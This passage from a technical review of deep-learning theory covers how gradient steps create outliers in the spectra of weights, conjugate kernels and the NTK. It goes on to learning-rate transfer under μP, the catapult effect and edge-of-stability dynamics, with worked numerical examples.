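These learning rates assume Ba and colleagues' scaling. In the NTK parameterisation, the same relative change in W needs a learning rate about d times as large. For the 1500 by 1000 network in the four-way comparison, a single full-batch step would need η well above 1000 to create an outlier, but the step already overshoots along the top NTK eigenvector when η is about 2 × 2000/14 ≈ 290. The outliers that Wang and colleagues saw at learning rates around 10 must therefore have built up over many steps.

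### From the weights to the conjugate kernel

The outlier in W carries over to the hidden activations. For an odd φ such as tanh, Ba and colleagues show that the average of φ(Wx)φ(Wx)ᵀ over inputs is close to μ₁²WWᵀ + μ₂²I, where μ₂² = E[φ(z)²] − μ₁² measures the nonlinear part of φ. An isolated eigenvalue of WWᵀ therefore produces an isolated eigenvalue of the averaged matrix. They only conjectured the corresponding result for the CK of a finite sample. Wang, Wu and Fan later derived the position of the CK's outlier and the alignment of its eigenvector with the labels, for test data independent of the gradient step, in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (2024).

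The CK can have outliers for other reasons. Wang, Wu and Fan also study networks with random weights and structured inputs, such as several clusters of points. A strong enough cluster direction produces an outlier in the CK before any training, although the signal weakens from layer to layer. Some activation functions that are not odd add outliers that carry no information about the data. Even an outlier that reflects real structure in the inputs can be useless for predicting the labels. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for one such data model, no separated outlier of the CK aligns with the labels.

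### An outlier without nonlinear learning

To measure whether the step helps, Ba and colleagues freeze the updated W and fit new output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They fit on a fresh sample so that W is independent of it. The test error depends on how η scales with the width.

If η stays of order 1 as the network grows, the trained features obey Gaussian equivalence. For the purpose of computing the test error, one can replace the hidden activations φ(Wx) by

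μ₁Wx + μ₂z,

where z is a vector of independent Gaussian noise. The nonlinear part of each activation acts as noise because the hidden units' weight vectors remain nearly perpendicular to one another. Ridge regression on the replacement features can only produce a linear function of x plus noise. The test error therefore cannot fall below the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part. The same floor limits the initial CK and NTK and a large class of standard kernels.

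For the ReLU teacher, the nonlinear part accounts for about 0.09 of a total variance of 0.34. At η = 5 the weight matrix has a clear outlier aligned with β, yet the fitted network still misses at least this 27% of the variance. (The result requires labels with mean zero. Subtracting the mean raises the threshold for the outlier from 3.2 to about 3.4.)

The step reduces the test error even when no outlier appears. Ba and colleagues prove that for an odd φ the error falls by a positive amount in the limit whenever μ₁, μ₁* and η are all nonzero. At η = 2 the ReLU example has no outlier and no overlap between the top singular vector and β, but the features are already better than random ones. The threshold determines when the signal separates from the bulk of the spectrum, but a regression that uses all the singular vectors can benefit from a weaker signal. The gain shrinks to zero as h/d goes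 to infinity, because a very wide random layer already does nearly as well.

Gaussian equivalence holds for any fixed number of steps at η of order 1, but not for a number that grows with the sample size. In a simulation with d = 512, η = 0.1 and ReLU activations in both the network and the teacher, the network began to learn the nonlinear part of the teacher after about 30 steps. From then on, the theory overestimated the test error.

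### Steps that grow with the width

In the second scaling, η is of order √h. The change in W is then as large as W in Frobenius norm, as in the first step under μP.

After such a step, the input to hidden unit i is approximately κᵢ(β·x) + ξ, where ξ is a standard normal contribution from the initial weights and κᵢ is proportional to ηvᵢ. (This ignores the noise in β̂, which is small when n/d is large.) Averaging over many units with the same κ removes ξ and leaves a nonlinear function of β·x alone. Ba and colleagues measure how well such a function can match a teacher f*(x) = σ*(β·x) by

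τ* = inf over κ of E[(σ*(z) − E_ξ φ(κz + ξ))²],

where z and ξ are independent standard normal variables. For bounded φ and large enough n/d, they prove that the test error is at most 10τ* plus terms that vanish as n/d grows.

One large step can learn a nonlinear function, but only if the network's activation φ suits the teacher's function σ*. If both are the error function erf, averaging over ξ turns erf(κz) into erf(κz/√3), so κ = √3 reproduces the teacher exactly. Then τ* = 0 and the test error is of order d/n. With tanh for both, the error falls below the kernel floor when n/d is large enough. With softplus for both, τ* is about 0.03, and in simulations the error levelled off above zero even with large steps.

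The exact constant in front of √h hardly matters for this argument, because the output weights vᵢ are random. The units therefore have different effective learning rates, and some will be close to the best κ.

The two scalings are sharply distinct only in the limit. For a network with 2000 hidden units, √h is about 45, so η = 5 could count as a constant or as 0.11√h. A weight spectrum with one outlier is compatible with both scalings, so it is not enough to determine whether the network has learned anything nonlinear.

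### One outlier for each polynomial degree

The feature matrix, which holds every hidden unit's activation on every example, is more informative than W between the two scalings. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, let η grow as n^α with α between 0 and 1/2. Their η means the same as Ba and colleagues' η.

The step shifts the input to hidden unit i on example x by ημ₁vᵢ(β̂·x). Since vᵢ is of order 1/√h, the shift is of order η/√h, which is small, and φ can be expanded in powers of it. The term of degree k adds to the feature matrix an amount

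c_k (ημ₁)ᵏ vᵢᵏ (β̂·x)ᵏ,

where c_k is the average k-th derivative of φ divided by k!. Over all examples and hidden units, this is a rank-one matrix whose direction on the example side is the k-th power of the linear prediction β̂·x.

A count of orders gives the number of outliers. The entries of the degree-k term are of order n^(k(α − 1/2)), and a rank-one matrix with n rows and a proportional number of columns has a singular value of order n times its typical entry. The largest singular value of the random part is of order √n. Their ratio is

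n^(1/2 − k(1/2 − α)),

which grows with n when α > (k − 1)/(2k). For α between (ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ + 2), the terms of degrees 1 to ℓ stand out, and the feature matrix gains ℓ outliers. The second appears at α = 1/4, the third at 1/3 and the fourth at 3/8.

At α = 0.29, the exponents for the first three degrees are 0.29, 0.08 and −0.13, so ℓ = 2. For n = 1000, the ratios are about 7.4, 1.7 and 0.4, ignoring constants. Moniri and colleagues simulated this case with 500 hidden units, 300 input dimensions and a ReLU activation shifted to have mean zero. Two outliers appeared, and their singular vectors aligned with β̂·x and (β̂·x)². This count assumes that c₁ and c₂ are nonzero. With tanh, c₂ is zero, so the second outlier would be missing.

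These outliers affect test error. For α below 1/4 the feature matrix has one outlier, and Moniri and colleagues prove that the improvement in test error comes entirely from the teacher's linear part. Between 1/4 and 1/3, test error improves further by an amount proportional to the square of the teacher's quadratic coefficient. They checked this with two targets that share the same linear part, one with added noise and the other with a quadratic term of the same variance. The errors on the two targets fell together until α reached about 1/4 and then separated.

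Both gains vanish if the teacher has no linear part, because β̂ then contains no information about β and all the new features are powers of β̂·x. The outliers would still appear, since their number depends on the size of β̂, not its direction.

In practice, the successive ranges of α correspond to learning rates that are close together. For n = 1000, α = 1/4 corresponds to η ≈ 5.6, α = 1/3 to η = 10 and α = 1/2 to η ≈ 32. The constants that the theory ignores can easily shift a network from one range to the next. The theory therefore predicts the order in which the features appear more reliably than the learning rate at which each one appears.

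### The largest step and the tail of the feature spectrum

As α approaches 1/2, the number of outliers grows without limit, and Moniri and colleagues leave the endpoint open. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, solve it for a gradient computed on a batch much larger than d. (They write this step as η of order d, which is the same step as √h in the notation of Ba and colleagues.)

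At this step size, the bulk of the feature spectrum also changes. In an example with a ReLU network and a sine teacher, training widens the bulk and lengthens its upper tail. Dandi and colleagues interpret this as the initial bulk merging with some of the growing number of outliers. The calculation also suggests a more direct explanation. After a maximal step, β·x shifts the input to each hidden unit by an amount of order 1, which changes the slope of the unit's response to the rest of x. Different examples therefore produce activations with different variances, and mixing them widens the spectrum.

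The weight matrix W has a much simpler spectrum. With such a large batch, W after the step equals the initial random matrix plus a rank-one term, up to an error whose largest singular value goes to zero. Its bulk stays the same and it has one outlier, while the features computed from it have a stretched bulk. A weight histogram and a CK histogram from the same network can therefore fall into different categories.

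Dandi and colleagues point out that the longer tail resembles the heavier tails that appear after large steps of SGD and Adam. They prove that one large step stretches the feature spectrum, but they do not derive a power law. Their result concerns the features and not the weights, so it does not explain heavy-tailed weight matrices.

Dandi and colleagues also show that the spread of the initial output weights limits what the features can express. If all the vᵢ are equal, every hidden unit receives the same κ, and an erf network can express only monotone functions of β·x. With two different values, it can also express functions that rise and fall. In simulations with a ReLU network and a tanh teacher, initial output weights with two or four different values gave a clearly lower test error than a single value.

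### A second step, and the effect of reusing the data

A single step gives W only one new direction. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, add a second, with learning rates η₁ of order h^α₁ and η₂ of order h^α₂, both exponents below 1/2. At the second step the slopes φ′ depend on the linear prediction ŷⱼ = β̂·xⱼ learned in the first. Expanding them in powers of ŷⱼ gives a series of new directions,

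β̂₂,ₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ ŷⱼᵏ xⱼ, for k = 0, 1, 2, ….

The k = 0 term only adds to the outlier from the first step. The term for k ≥ 1 changes W by a matrix whose largest singular value is of order h^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), and it matters only if this exponent is not negative. The number of new directions is therefore

⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋,

with an upper limit of L − 1 if φ is a polynomial of degree L. For α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45, the ratio is 0.45/0.2 = 2.25, which gives two new directions. Their exponents are 0.25 and 0.05, while the third would have −0.15. Together with the direction from the first step, W can have three outliers. An odd activation again removes some of them, because the k-th term is proportional to c_{k+1}.

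If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, the second step adds no new direction. If both steps also use the same batch, they are equivalent to one step with learning rate η₁ + η₂. Repeating a small step a fixed number of times thus produces the same spectrum as one step of the combined size.

The new directions differ most from the first when both steps use the same data. Then β̂ already contains the term yⱼxⱼ/n, and since ‖xⱼ‖² is close to d, the prediction ŷⱼ includes about (d/n)yⱼ. The product yⱼŷⱼᵏ therefore contains higher powers of the label, which can have a linear part even if the label itself has none. With a fresh batch, ŷⱼ lacks this term, and Moniri and Hassani prove that W gains no alignment with a target direction that lacks a linear part.

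One example is the cubic target y = z³ − 3z with z = β·x, whose linear part is zero. For k = 1, the overlap of β̂₂,ₖ with β tends to zero even with a reused batch. For k = 2, it tends to (d/n)²E[zy³] = 324(d/n)². In a simulation with 40,000 examples, 14,000 dimensions and 20,000 tanh units, at α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, W had one outlier after the first step and two after the second. The k = 1 term vanishes for tanh. The second singular vector aligned with β only when the batch was reused, not when it was fresh. In both cases the top singular vector was β̂, which is pure noise for this target, so examining only the largest outlier would have missed the learned direction.

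Reusing the batch does not help with every target. For an even function such as |β·x|, every power of the label is also even, and Moniri and Hassani's formula gives zero overlap for every k.

### What the idealised training leaves out

All of these gradient-step analyses train the layers separately. The output weights stay at their random values while W moves, and ridge regression then replaces them, usually using separate data. When both layers train together, the output weights grow toward useful values, which changes how strongly each hidden unit moves at the next step. The residuals also shrink as the fit improves. Moniri and Hassani avoid the shrinking residuals by using a loss that falls as the network's output becomes more correlated with the labels, without subtracting the output from the labels. This is a good approximation at the start of training, when the output is near zero,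 but not late in training.

Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction also simplify the problem. If the inputs had covariance Σ, the average of yx would point along Σβ instead of β, and the first outlier would lean toward the directions in which the inputs vary most. Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, so an outlier in a network trained on them may reflect the inputs as much as the labels.

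A few large steps also miss directions that a network learns only later. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies longer runs of gradient descent, for networks with a fixed number of hidden units and n proportional to d. Gradient descent first learns the directions that the large early gradients span. The paper derives a threshold in n/d for learning the target's hidden directions. This threshold corresponds to a transition in the spectrum of the Hessian of the loss after this first phase.

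## How outliers grow over many steps and at different widths

The one-step threshold treats the gradient's signal as independent of the random matrix that training adds it to. This approximation is good for the first step but soon becomes inaccurate. Lauditi and colleagues calculate how outliers move over many steps. In their linear networks, the outliers follow almost the same path at every width under μP, but not under the NTK parameterisation. This may help explain why a learning rate chosen on a small model often works on a large one.

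### Updates that depend on the random starting weights

For each training example, a gradient step adds a multiple of gφᵀ to a hidden weight matrix W in a deep network, where φ holds the activations that enter W and g is the gradient signal from later layers. In a linear network, both vectors are independent of W at the first step, because φ depends only on earlier layers and g only on later ones. But the gradients of the earlier layers pass back through W, so after one step those layers' weights and activations depend on W.

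This dependence can move an outlier or remove the threshold. Suppose a large square random matrix has singular values that fill the interval from 0 to 2. Adding an independent rank-one matrix of strength 0.5 creates no outlier, because the threshold is 1. If the rank-one matrix instead points along the random matrix's own top singular vectors, its strength adds to the top singular value, which rises from 2 to 2.5. Training produces updates between these extremes, so formulas that assume independence can mispredict the outlier's position.

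### A theory with two levels

Lauditi and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems. In a very wide layer, neurons affect one another only through averages over the whole layer, and these averages are nearly the same for every random draw. They can therefore model the layer as a single typical neuron driven by noise with the right statistics.

The training level of the theory follows this typical neuron from step to step and produces two kinds of numbers. Correlations measure how similar the vectors φ are at any two steps, and likewise for g. Responses measure how much φ at one step would change after a small change in W₀ᵀg at another, where W₀ is the initial matrix. The responses capture the updates' dependence on W₀ and would be zero without it.

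The spectral level uses these numbers to find the outliers. It follows an auxiliary vector that evolves under WᵀW and calculates the vector's overlap with the directions that training has added. At an isolated eigenvalue, this overlap diverges. With S rank-one terms in the total update, the condition for a divergence at position z is

det A(z) = 0,

where A(z) is a 4S × 4S matrix built from the correlations, the responses and the Marchenko-Pastur law. Each solution outside the bulk is the position of an outlier, and if there is no solution, there is no outlier. For a single independent term, the condition reduces to the ordinary BBP equation. In practice, Lauditi and colleagues scan over z and look for points where the smallest singular value of A(z) drops almost to zero. The cost grows as S³, which limits the calculation to fairly short training runs.

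The BBP time is the first step at which the condition has a solution, which is when an outlier first leaves the bulk. Up to S outliers can eventually appear, but there are usually far fewer because successive gradients point in similar directions. For example, in a linear network with C outputs, T steps add CT rank-one terms but produce about C outliers.

The theory covers extremely wide nonlinear networks, with the batch size, input dimension and number of steps fixed as the width grows. It also covers linear networks in the linear-width limit, and only this setting allows a comparison between widths that differ in performance. In a simulation, a tanh network with three hidden layers learned a quadratic function of one direction in ten dimensions, and the predicted outliers matched the measured ones. The theory also reproduced the irregular path of the largest eigenvalue under mini-batch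 SGD.

### The output multiplier

The network in this theory divides its output sum by γN, where N is the width, and trains at a learning rate of ηγ²N. One step changes W by an amount proportional to ηγ. Since the output contains a factor of 1/γ, the change in the output is proportional to η alone. Networks with different values of γ therefore start learning at about the same speed, but a larger γ moves the weights further for a given change in the output.

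When γ is near 0, the network stays in the lazy regime. In the linear networks of Lauditi and colleagues, a larger γ moved the outliers further from the bulk after the same number of steps. Comparing the outliers of two networks at the same η can therefore be misleading if their output scales differ.

### Why width matters less under μP

The NTK parameterisation corresponds to γ = 1/√N, so the output factor 1/(γN) becomes 1/√N and the learning rate ηγ²N becomes η. Widening a network from 100 to 10,000 hidden units then lowers γ from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the updates weaker relative to the random bulk. Under μP, γ stays constant as width grows.

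In a two-layer linear network, this difference carries over to the NTK. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, and up to a constant factor, the NTK's eigenvalues are those of WᵀW/N, each increased by the same amount, ‖v‖²/N, where v is the vector of output weights. An outlier in the weights is therefore also an outlier in the NTK.

Before training, the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is at the edge of the bulk, which depends on width even under μP. The edge is at 4 when the width N equals the input dimension D, and at about 1.56 when N = 16D. Once an outlier escapes the bulk, at the BBP time, it becomes the largest eigenvalue. Lauditi and colleagues found that after this time, the largest NTK eigenvalue grows almost identically at all widths under μP, but its growth still depends strongly on width under the NTK parameterisation.

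Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, showed that a layer keeps learning features at any width if the largest singular values of its weight matrix and of each update both scale as √(outputs/inputs). For a square layer, both should stay constant as width grows.

The Frobenius norm understates how much a rank-one update affects the activations. A 10,000 by 10,000 random matrix whose largest singular value is 2 has a Frobenius norm of about 100. A rank-one update of strength 1 is 1% as large by Frobenius norm, but half as large by largest singular value. The largest singular value is the relevant measure for the activations, because a gradient update aligns with the inputs that produced it. Under μP, an update of this strength can produce a visible outlier at any width.

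### Learning-rate transfer

Learning-rate transfer means tuning η on a small model and using the same value on a larger one. This saves a lot of computation, but why it works is not obvious, since the larger model usually reaches a lower loss. Lauditi and colleagues explain it through stability, because the largest NTK eigenvalue limits the learning rate. In their linear networks, the largest stable learning rate changed little with width under μP and agreed with the limit calculated from that eigenvalue. Under the NTK parameterisation, the limit changed with width and transfer failed.

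The largest stable rate is not necessarily the best one, however. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network with one trainable matrix and a kernel that stays fixed during training. For long runs on m examples, the best constant learning rate approaches

2m/(λ_max + λ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of the kernel matrix in the infinite-width limit, and the labels have a component along both eigenvectors. The stability limit is 2m/λ_max. If λ_min is a third of λ_max, the best rate is only three quarters of the limit. The two nearly coincide when λ_min is very small. A width-stable top eigenvalue therefore supports transfer, but the rest of the spectrum can matter too.

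How quickly the best learning rate converges as width grows also matters. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, compare two quantities: the difference between the best losses at width n and at infinite width, and the extra loss an infinitely wide model incurs by using the learning rate tuned at width n. They call transfer fast if the second shrinks faster than the first. Near its minimum the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate, so if the difference in best loss falls as n^(−a) and the error in the tuned rate as n^(−b), transfer is fast when b > a/2. This is also the condition under which tuning a small model makes better use of a compute budget than tuning the large one directly.

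μP alone does not guarantee fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with Adam to decide whether a 64-dimensional Gaussian input lies outside a ball. The best learning rate drifted upward with width, slowly enough that transfer seemed to offer no advantage over direct tuning. Sakai and Imaizumi prove fast transfer in their linear model when the number of steps grows more slowly than √n, but they also construct an exception. If all the kernel's eigenvalues are equal, the infinitely wide network can fit its training data in one step. At finite width, random differences between the eigenvalues leave some error, and the cost of an imperfect learning rate is then of the same order as the difference in loss. The best rate still converges in this example, so convergence alone is not enough.

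#### A stable part of the update

To find out why transfer works so well in practice, Ghosh and colleagues measure how much different directions contribute to the reduction in loss. For a matrix with gradient G and update ΔW, they take the symmetric part of GᵀΔW. Its eigenvalues sum to the first-order change in loss, and the k largest in absolute value show how much of that change comes from a few directions. Before this, they average the weights over recent steps to remove oscillations that would make the first-order approximation inaccurate.

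Ghosh and colleagues applied this to four-layer Llama-style transformers trained on Wikipedia text with Adam under μP. The top 60 directions in each matrix accounted for most of the reduction in loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions improved with width, but a learning rate tuned at width 128 was still nearly optimal up to width 2048. To explain this, they propose that the stable directions largely determine the best learning rate, while the contribution of the others depends only weakly on the learning rate. Their evidence is qualitative because they could not measure the convergence rates precisely at this scale.

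Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, spread the reduction in loss over many more directions, and only about the top 10 remained stable across widths. With Muon, the learning rate tuned at width 128 performed noticeably worse on large models than the best rate for those models. Transfer improved when Ghosh and colleagues limited the rank of the updates in Dion, a related optimizer. This fits the low-rank explanation, although the split between directions still looked similar to Muon's.

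Learning rate transfer across widths can also depend on which examples are used to measure the loss. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, transfer was almost perfect for the easiest quarter of the validation images, but for the hardest 5%, the best learning rate fell as width increased.

The stable directions in these transformers are directions of the updates, so they need not appear as outliers in W. They are similar to the outliers that Lauditi and colleagues describe because, in both cases, a small part of the training dynamics stops changing with width at modest widths, while the loss keeps improving as width grows.

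### When the bulk changes shape

Lauditi and colleagues also checked the spectra of nonlinear networks on real data, training residual convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under μP for 1000 steps of SGD with batches of 128. The bulk stayed in place and a few outliers escaped, moving in much the same way at widths from 256 to 2048. The theory assumes that the width is much larger than the number of examples processed, which was 128,000 here, so its description of the spectrum seems to hold well beyond its formal range.

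On larger tasks, Lauditi and colleagues found that the trained spectrum no longer looked like the original bulk with a few outliers. In a ResNet18 of width 256 trained for one pass through ImageNet, the bulk shifted toward smaller values and a tail grew past the Marchenko-Pastur edge. They also trained six-layer GPT-style models with widths from 192 to 1536 on 4 billion tokens of web text, and the final spectrum did not fit the bulk-and-outliers description at any of these widths.

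The proposed explanation is the number of outputs. Each output can contribute its own direction to the gradient, so the rank of an update can grow with the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, far fewer than the width of every network here. ImageNet has 1000 classes, compared with a network width of 256, and the language models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and widths of at most 1536.

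Random matrix theory supports part of this explanation. In *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) add independent noise to a signal matrix whose nonzero singular values are all equal and whose rank is a fixed fraction r of its number of columns. A weak signal only deforms the bulk, but a strong one splits the spectrum into two continuous parts, the upper of which contains a fraction r of the eigenvalues.

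The splitting threshold rises steeply with r. For a square matrix with noise of unit scale, the squared signal strength must exceed approximately

1 + 2.38 r^(1/3)

when r is small. At r = 0.001 the threshold is about 1.24, compared with 1 for a single spike. Many moderately strong directions can thus reshape the bulk without producing a separate group of outliers, even if each would have produced an outlier by itself.

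Lauditi and colleagues calculate what training does in a linear network whose number of outputs C is proportional to its input dimension D, but only for one gradient step. At this step the initial weights, the output weights and the targets are still independent. If a two-layer network is also very wide, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N all start at 1. With η = 1, the step spreads them out, and the new upper edge is

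1 + γ²(1 + √(D/C))².

For γ = 1 and four times as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvalues spread from 1.25 to 3.25, so the whole bulk moves.

Learning-rate transfer does not require an isolated outlier, because the largest eigenvalue can settle as width increases without one. In the same example, the top edge at finite width is higher than its infinite-width limit by a fraction of about 3.3D/N. A network 33 times as wide as its input would be within roughly 10% of the limit. With γ = 0.1 the fraction is about 135D/N, so a lazier network must be much wider before its top eigenvalue stabilises.

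The one-step model does not fully explain the trained spectra. Its eigenvalues only increase in the infinite-width limit, whereas the ImageNet bulk moved left. Some of that shift may come from how Lauditi and colleagues normalised the spectrum. The runs also differ in optimiser as well as number of outputs, since the ImageNet and language models used Adam and the CIFAR-10 networks used SGD. The language models also had a weight decay of 0.1, which can shrink the random bulk by itself. Extending the theory to later steps would require tracking how a very large number of update directions become correlated across layers, which Lauditi and colleagues leave open.

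## How the step size limits the largest kernel eigenvalue

The largest NTK eigenvalue both limits the usable learning rate and is affected by it. During full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate η, the eigenvalue often rises to a ceiling that depends only on η, and then stays there. If the eigenvalue starts above the ceiling, training can sometimes bring it down within a few steps.

### From the kernel to the sharpness

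The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating the averaged squared loss (1/2n) Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ)² twice gives

∇²L = (1/n) JᵀJ + (1/n) Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²fⱼ,

where J is again the matrix of output derivatives, with K = JJᵀ. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K/n, because JJᵀa = λa implies JᵀJ(Jᵀa) = λ(Jᵀa). The second term shrinks with the residuals and vanishes when the network fits every label. Under squared loss, then, the sharpness is approximately λ_max(K)/n, and exactly that at zero loss.

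A one-dimensional quadratic shows where the ceiling comes from. On the loss ½Sx², a gradient step gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x.

The factor lies between −1 and 1 only if S < 2/η. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20. With S = 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and after 50 steps x is about 0.5% of its initial size. With S = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times its initial size. On a quadratic in many dimensions, the component of x along each Hessian eigenvector changes independently in this way, so x can diverge even if only one eigenvalue is above 2/η.

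In the four-way comparison, the tanh network's initial sharpness was about 0.007, roughly a sixtieth of the 0.4 limit for full-batch descent at η = 5.

### The catapult

If the sharpness starts above 2/η, a linear model diverges. A network may not, as Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed with a model simple enough to solve by hand. It is a two-layer linear network of width h with one training input x = 1 and the label 0. Its output is f = u·v/√h, its loss is f²/2, and its NTK is the single number λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/h. Substituting one gradient step for u and v into these definitions gives two exact equations:

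f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/h),

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/h)(ηλ − 4).

Suppose training starts with η = 1, h = 100, λ = 3 and f = 1. The upper limit for λ is 2, so training starts in the unstable range.

| Step | f | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.4 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.5 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.8 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

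At first f roughly doubles at each step while λ hardly changes, because the change in λ is proportional to f²/h, which is still small. Once f is comparable to √h = 10, λ falls quickly. It drops below 2 at step 5, after which the loss shrinks towards zero and λ settles near 0.18. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

In a wide network the initial value of ηλ determines the outcome:

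- Below 2, f shrinks before λ has changed noticeably, and training is lazy.
- Between 2 and 4, f grows and λ falls until training is stable again.
- Above 4, the last factor in the second equation is positive, so λ grows together with f and training diverges.

The catapult takes longer in wider networks because f must first grow to about √h, but its duration increases only logarithmically with the width h. Raising h from 100 to 10,000 adds about three steps. In the strict infinite-width limit with a fixed number of steps, λ never changes, and training diverges for any ηλ above 2. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the boundary between the lazy and catapult ranges becomes sharper as width grows, much like a phase transition.

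Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these ranges on a fully connected ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, both with squared loss. Let λ₀ be the initial top eigenvalue of K/n. Below η = 2/λ₀, the eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. Above it, the loss rose for fewer than 10 steps and the eigenvalue ended below 2/η. ReLU networks trained at rates up to about 12/λ₀, compared with the linear model's limit of 4/λ₀. They suggest that ReLU may provide another way of reducing curvature.

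The kernel can stay roughly fixed after a large drop in its top eigenvalue. In another experiment, Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced a network with its linear model after 10 steps, when the catapult was over. The linear model matched the full network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀. After the catapult, the network behaved like a method with a fixed kernel, though a different kernel from its initial one.

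The catapult also occurs with losses other than squared loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes one for logistic and exponential losses. With these losses, whether it occurs depends on how separable the two classes are.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The sharpness usually rises to the ceiling even when it starts well below it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used full-batch gradient descent to train a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost all of training but did not reach its ceiling of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

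At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached its ceiling of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the top Hessian eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps. On a quadratic the loss would have kept growing, but here it soon resumed its decline. In this second phase, called the edge of stability, the loss fell unevenly and the sharpness hovered at or slightly above 200 for the rest of training.

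The learning rate, not the shape of the loss, sets the ceiling on sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues lowered η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6000 steps, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new ceiling. For many of the networks, runs at different learning rates followed the same path through weight space, differing only in speed, until each reached its own ceiling.

Avoiding the ceiling would take many more training steps. When a VGG network (a standard convolutional design) was trained on all of CIFAR-10 with practically infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. Staying stable throughout would therefore require η below 0.0009 and more than 16,600 steps, whereas at η = 0.16 the network finished training in 329 steps.

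Cohen and colleagues found the same behaviour in eleven small architectures, a Transformer trained on text, and deep linear networks. They also saw the next few Hessian eigenvalues rise to about 2/η. The sharpness rises much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy datasets. Lauditi and colleagues showed in linear networks that width need not limit this rise under μP.

Progressive sharpening still has no general explanation, but the two-layer linear model suggests one contributing cause. Since ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² is at least 2|u·v|, λ is at least 2|f|/√h, so a network that starts with small weights can only produce a large output by increasing λ. This bound weakens as the width grows, which is consistent with the smaller rise in λ in wide networks.

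### How oscillations hold the sharpness down

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the ceiling with a term that a quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose the weights are a distance x from a reference point along the top Hessian eigenvector q, and let S be the sharpness at that point. To third order, the gradient at the displaced weights is

∇L + xSq + (x²/2)∇S.

The middle term causes the oscillation and changes sign whenever x does. The last term depends on x², so its direction doesn't depend on the sign of x. A descent step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, with an effective learning rate of ηx²/2.

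Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let a = −∇L·∇S measure how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let b = ‖∇S‖². Under some simplifying assumptions,

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x and y′ = y + η(a − bx²/2).

While x is small, the sharpness rises. Once y is positive, x grows at every step. When x² exceeds 2a/b, the sharpness starts to fall, and when y becomes negative the oscillation dies down and the cycle can begin again.

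These equations are exact for a toy loss from Li, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*:

L(s, x) = (50s + 200)x² − s + 5.

The loss in this example is a valley with its floor at x = 0. As s increases, the floor slopes down and the curvature across the valley, 100s + 400, grows. At η = 0.004, the largest stable curvature, 2/η, is 500, which the valley reaches at s = 1. Each step changes s by η(1 − 50x²), so s rises until |x| exceeds about 0.14 and then falls. If x is 0.001 when the curvature reaches 500, the curvature rises to about 530 before the oscillation in x is large enough to reduce it.

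Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent approximately minimises the loss subject to the sharpness being at most 2/η. They prove this, up to small errors, when only one eigenvalue is at 2/η and the loss meets several conditions that they checked on standard networks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, prove for a simple function that training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

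Several eigenvalues often reach the ceiling together, and their oscillations then interact in ways that are hard to follow step by step. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid the problem by averaging over the oscillations. With one eigenvalue at the ceiling, the averaged weights w follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S), with σ² = 2a/b.

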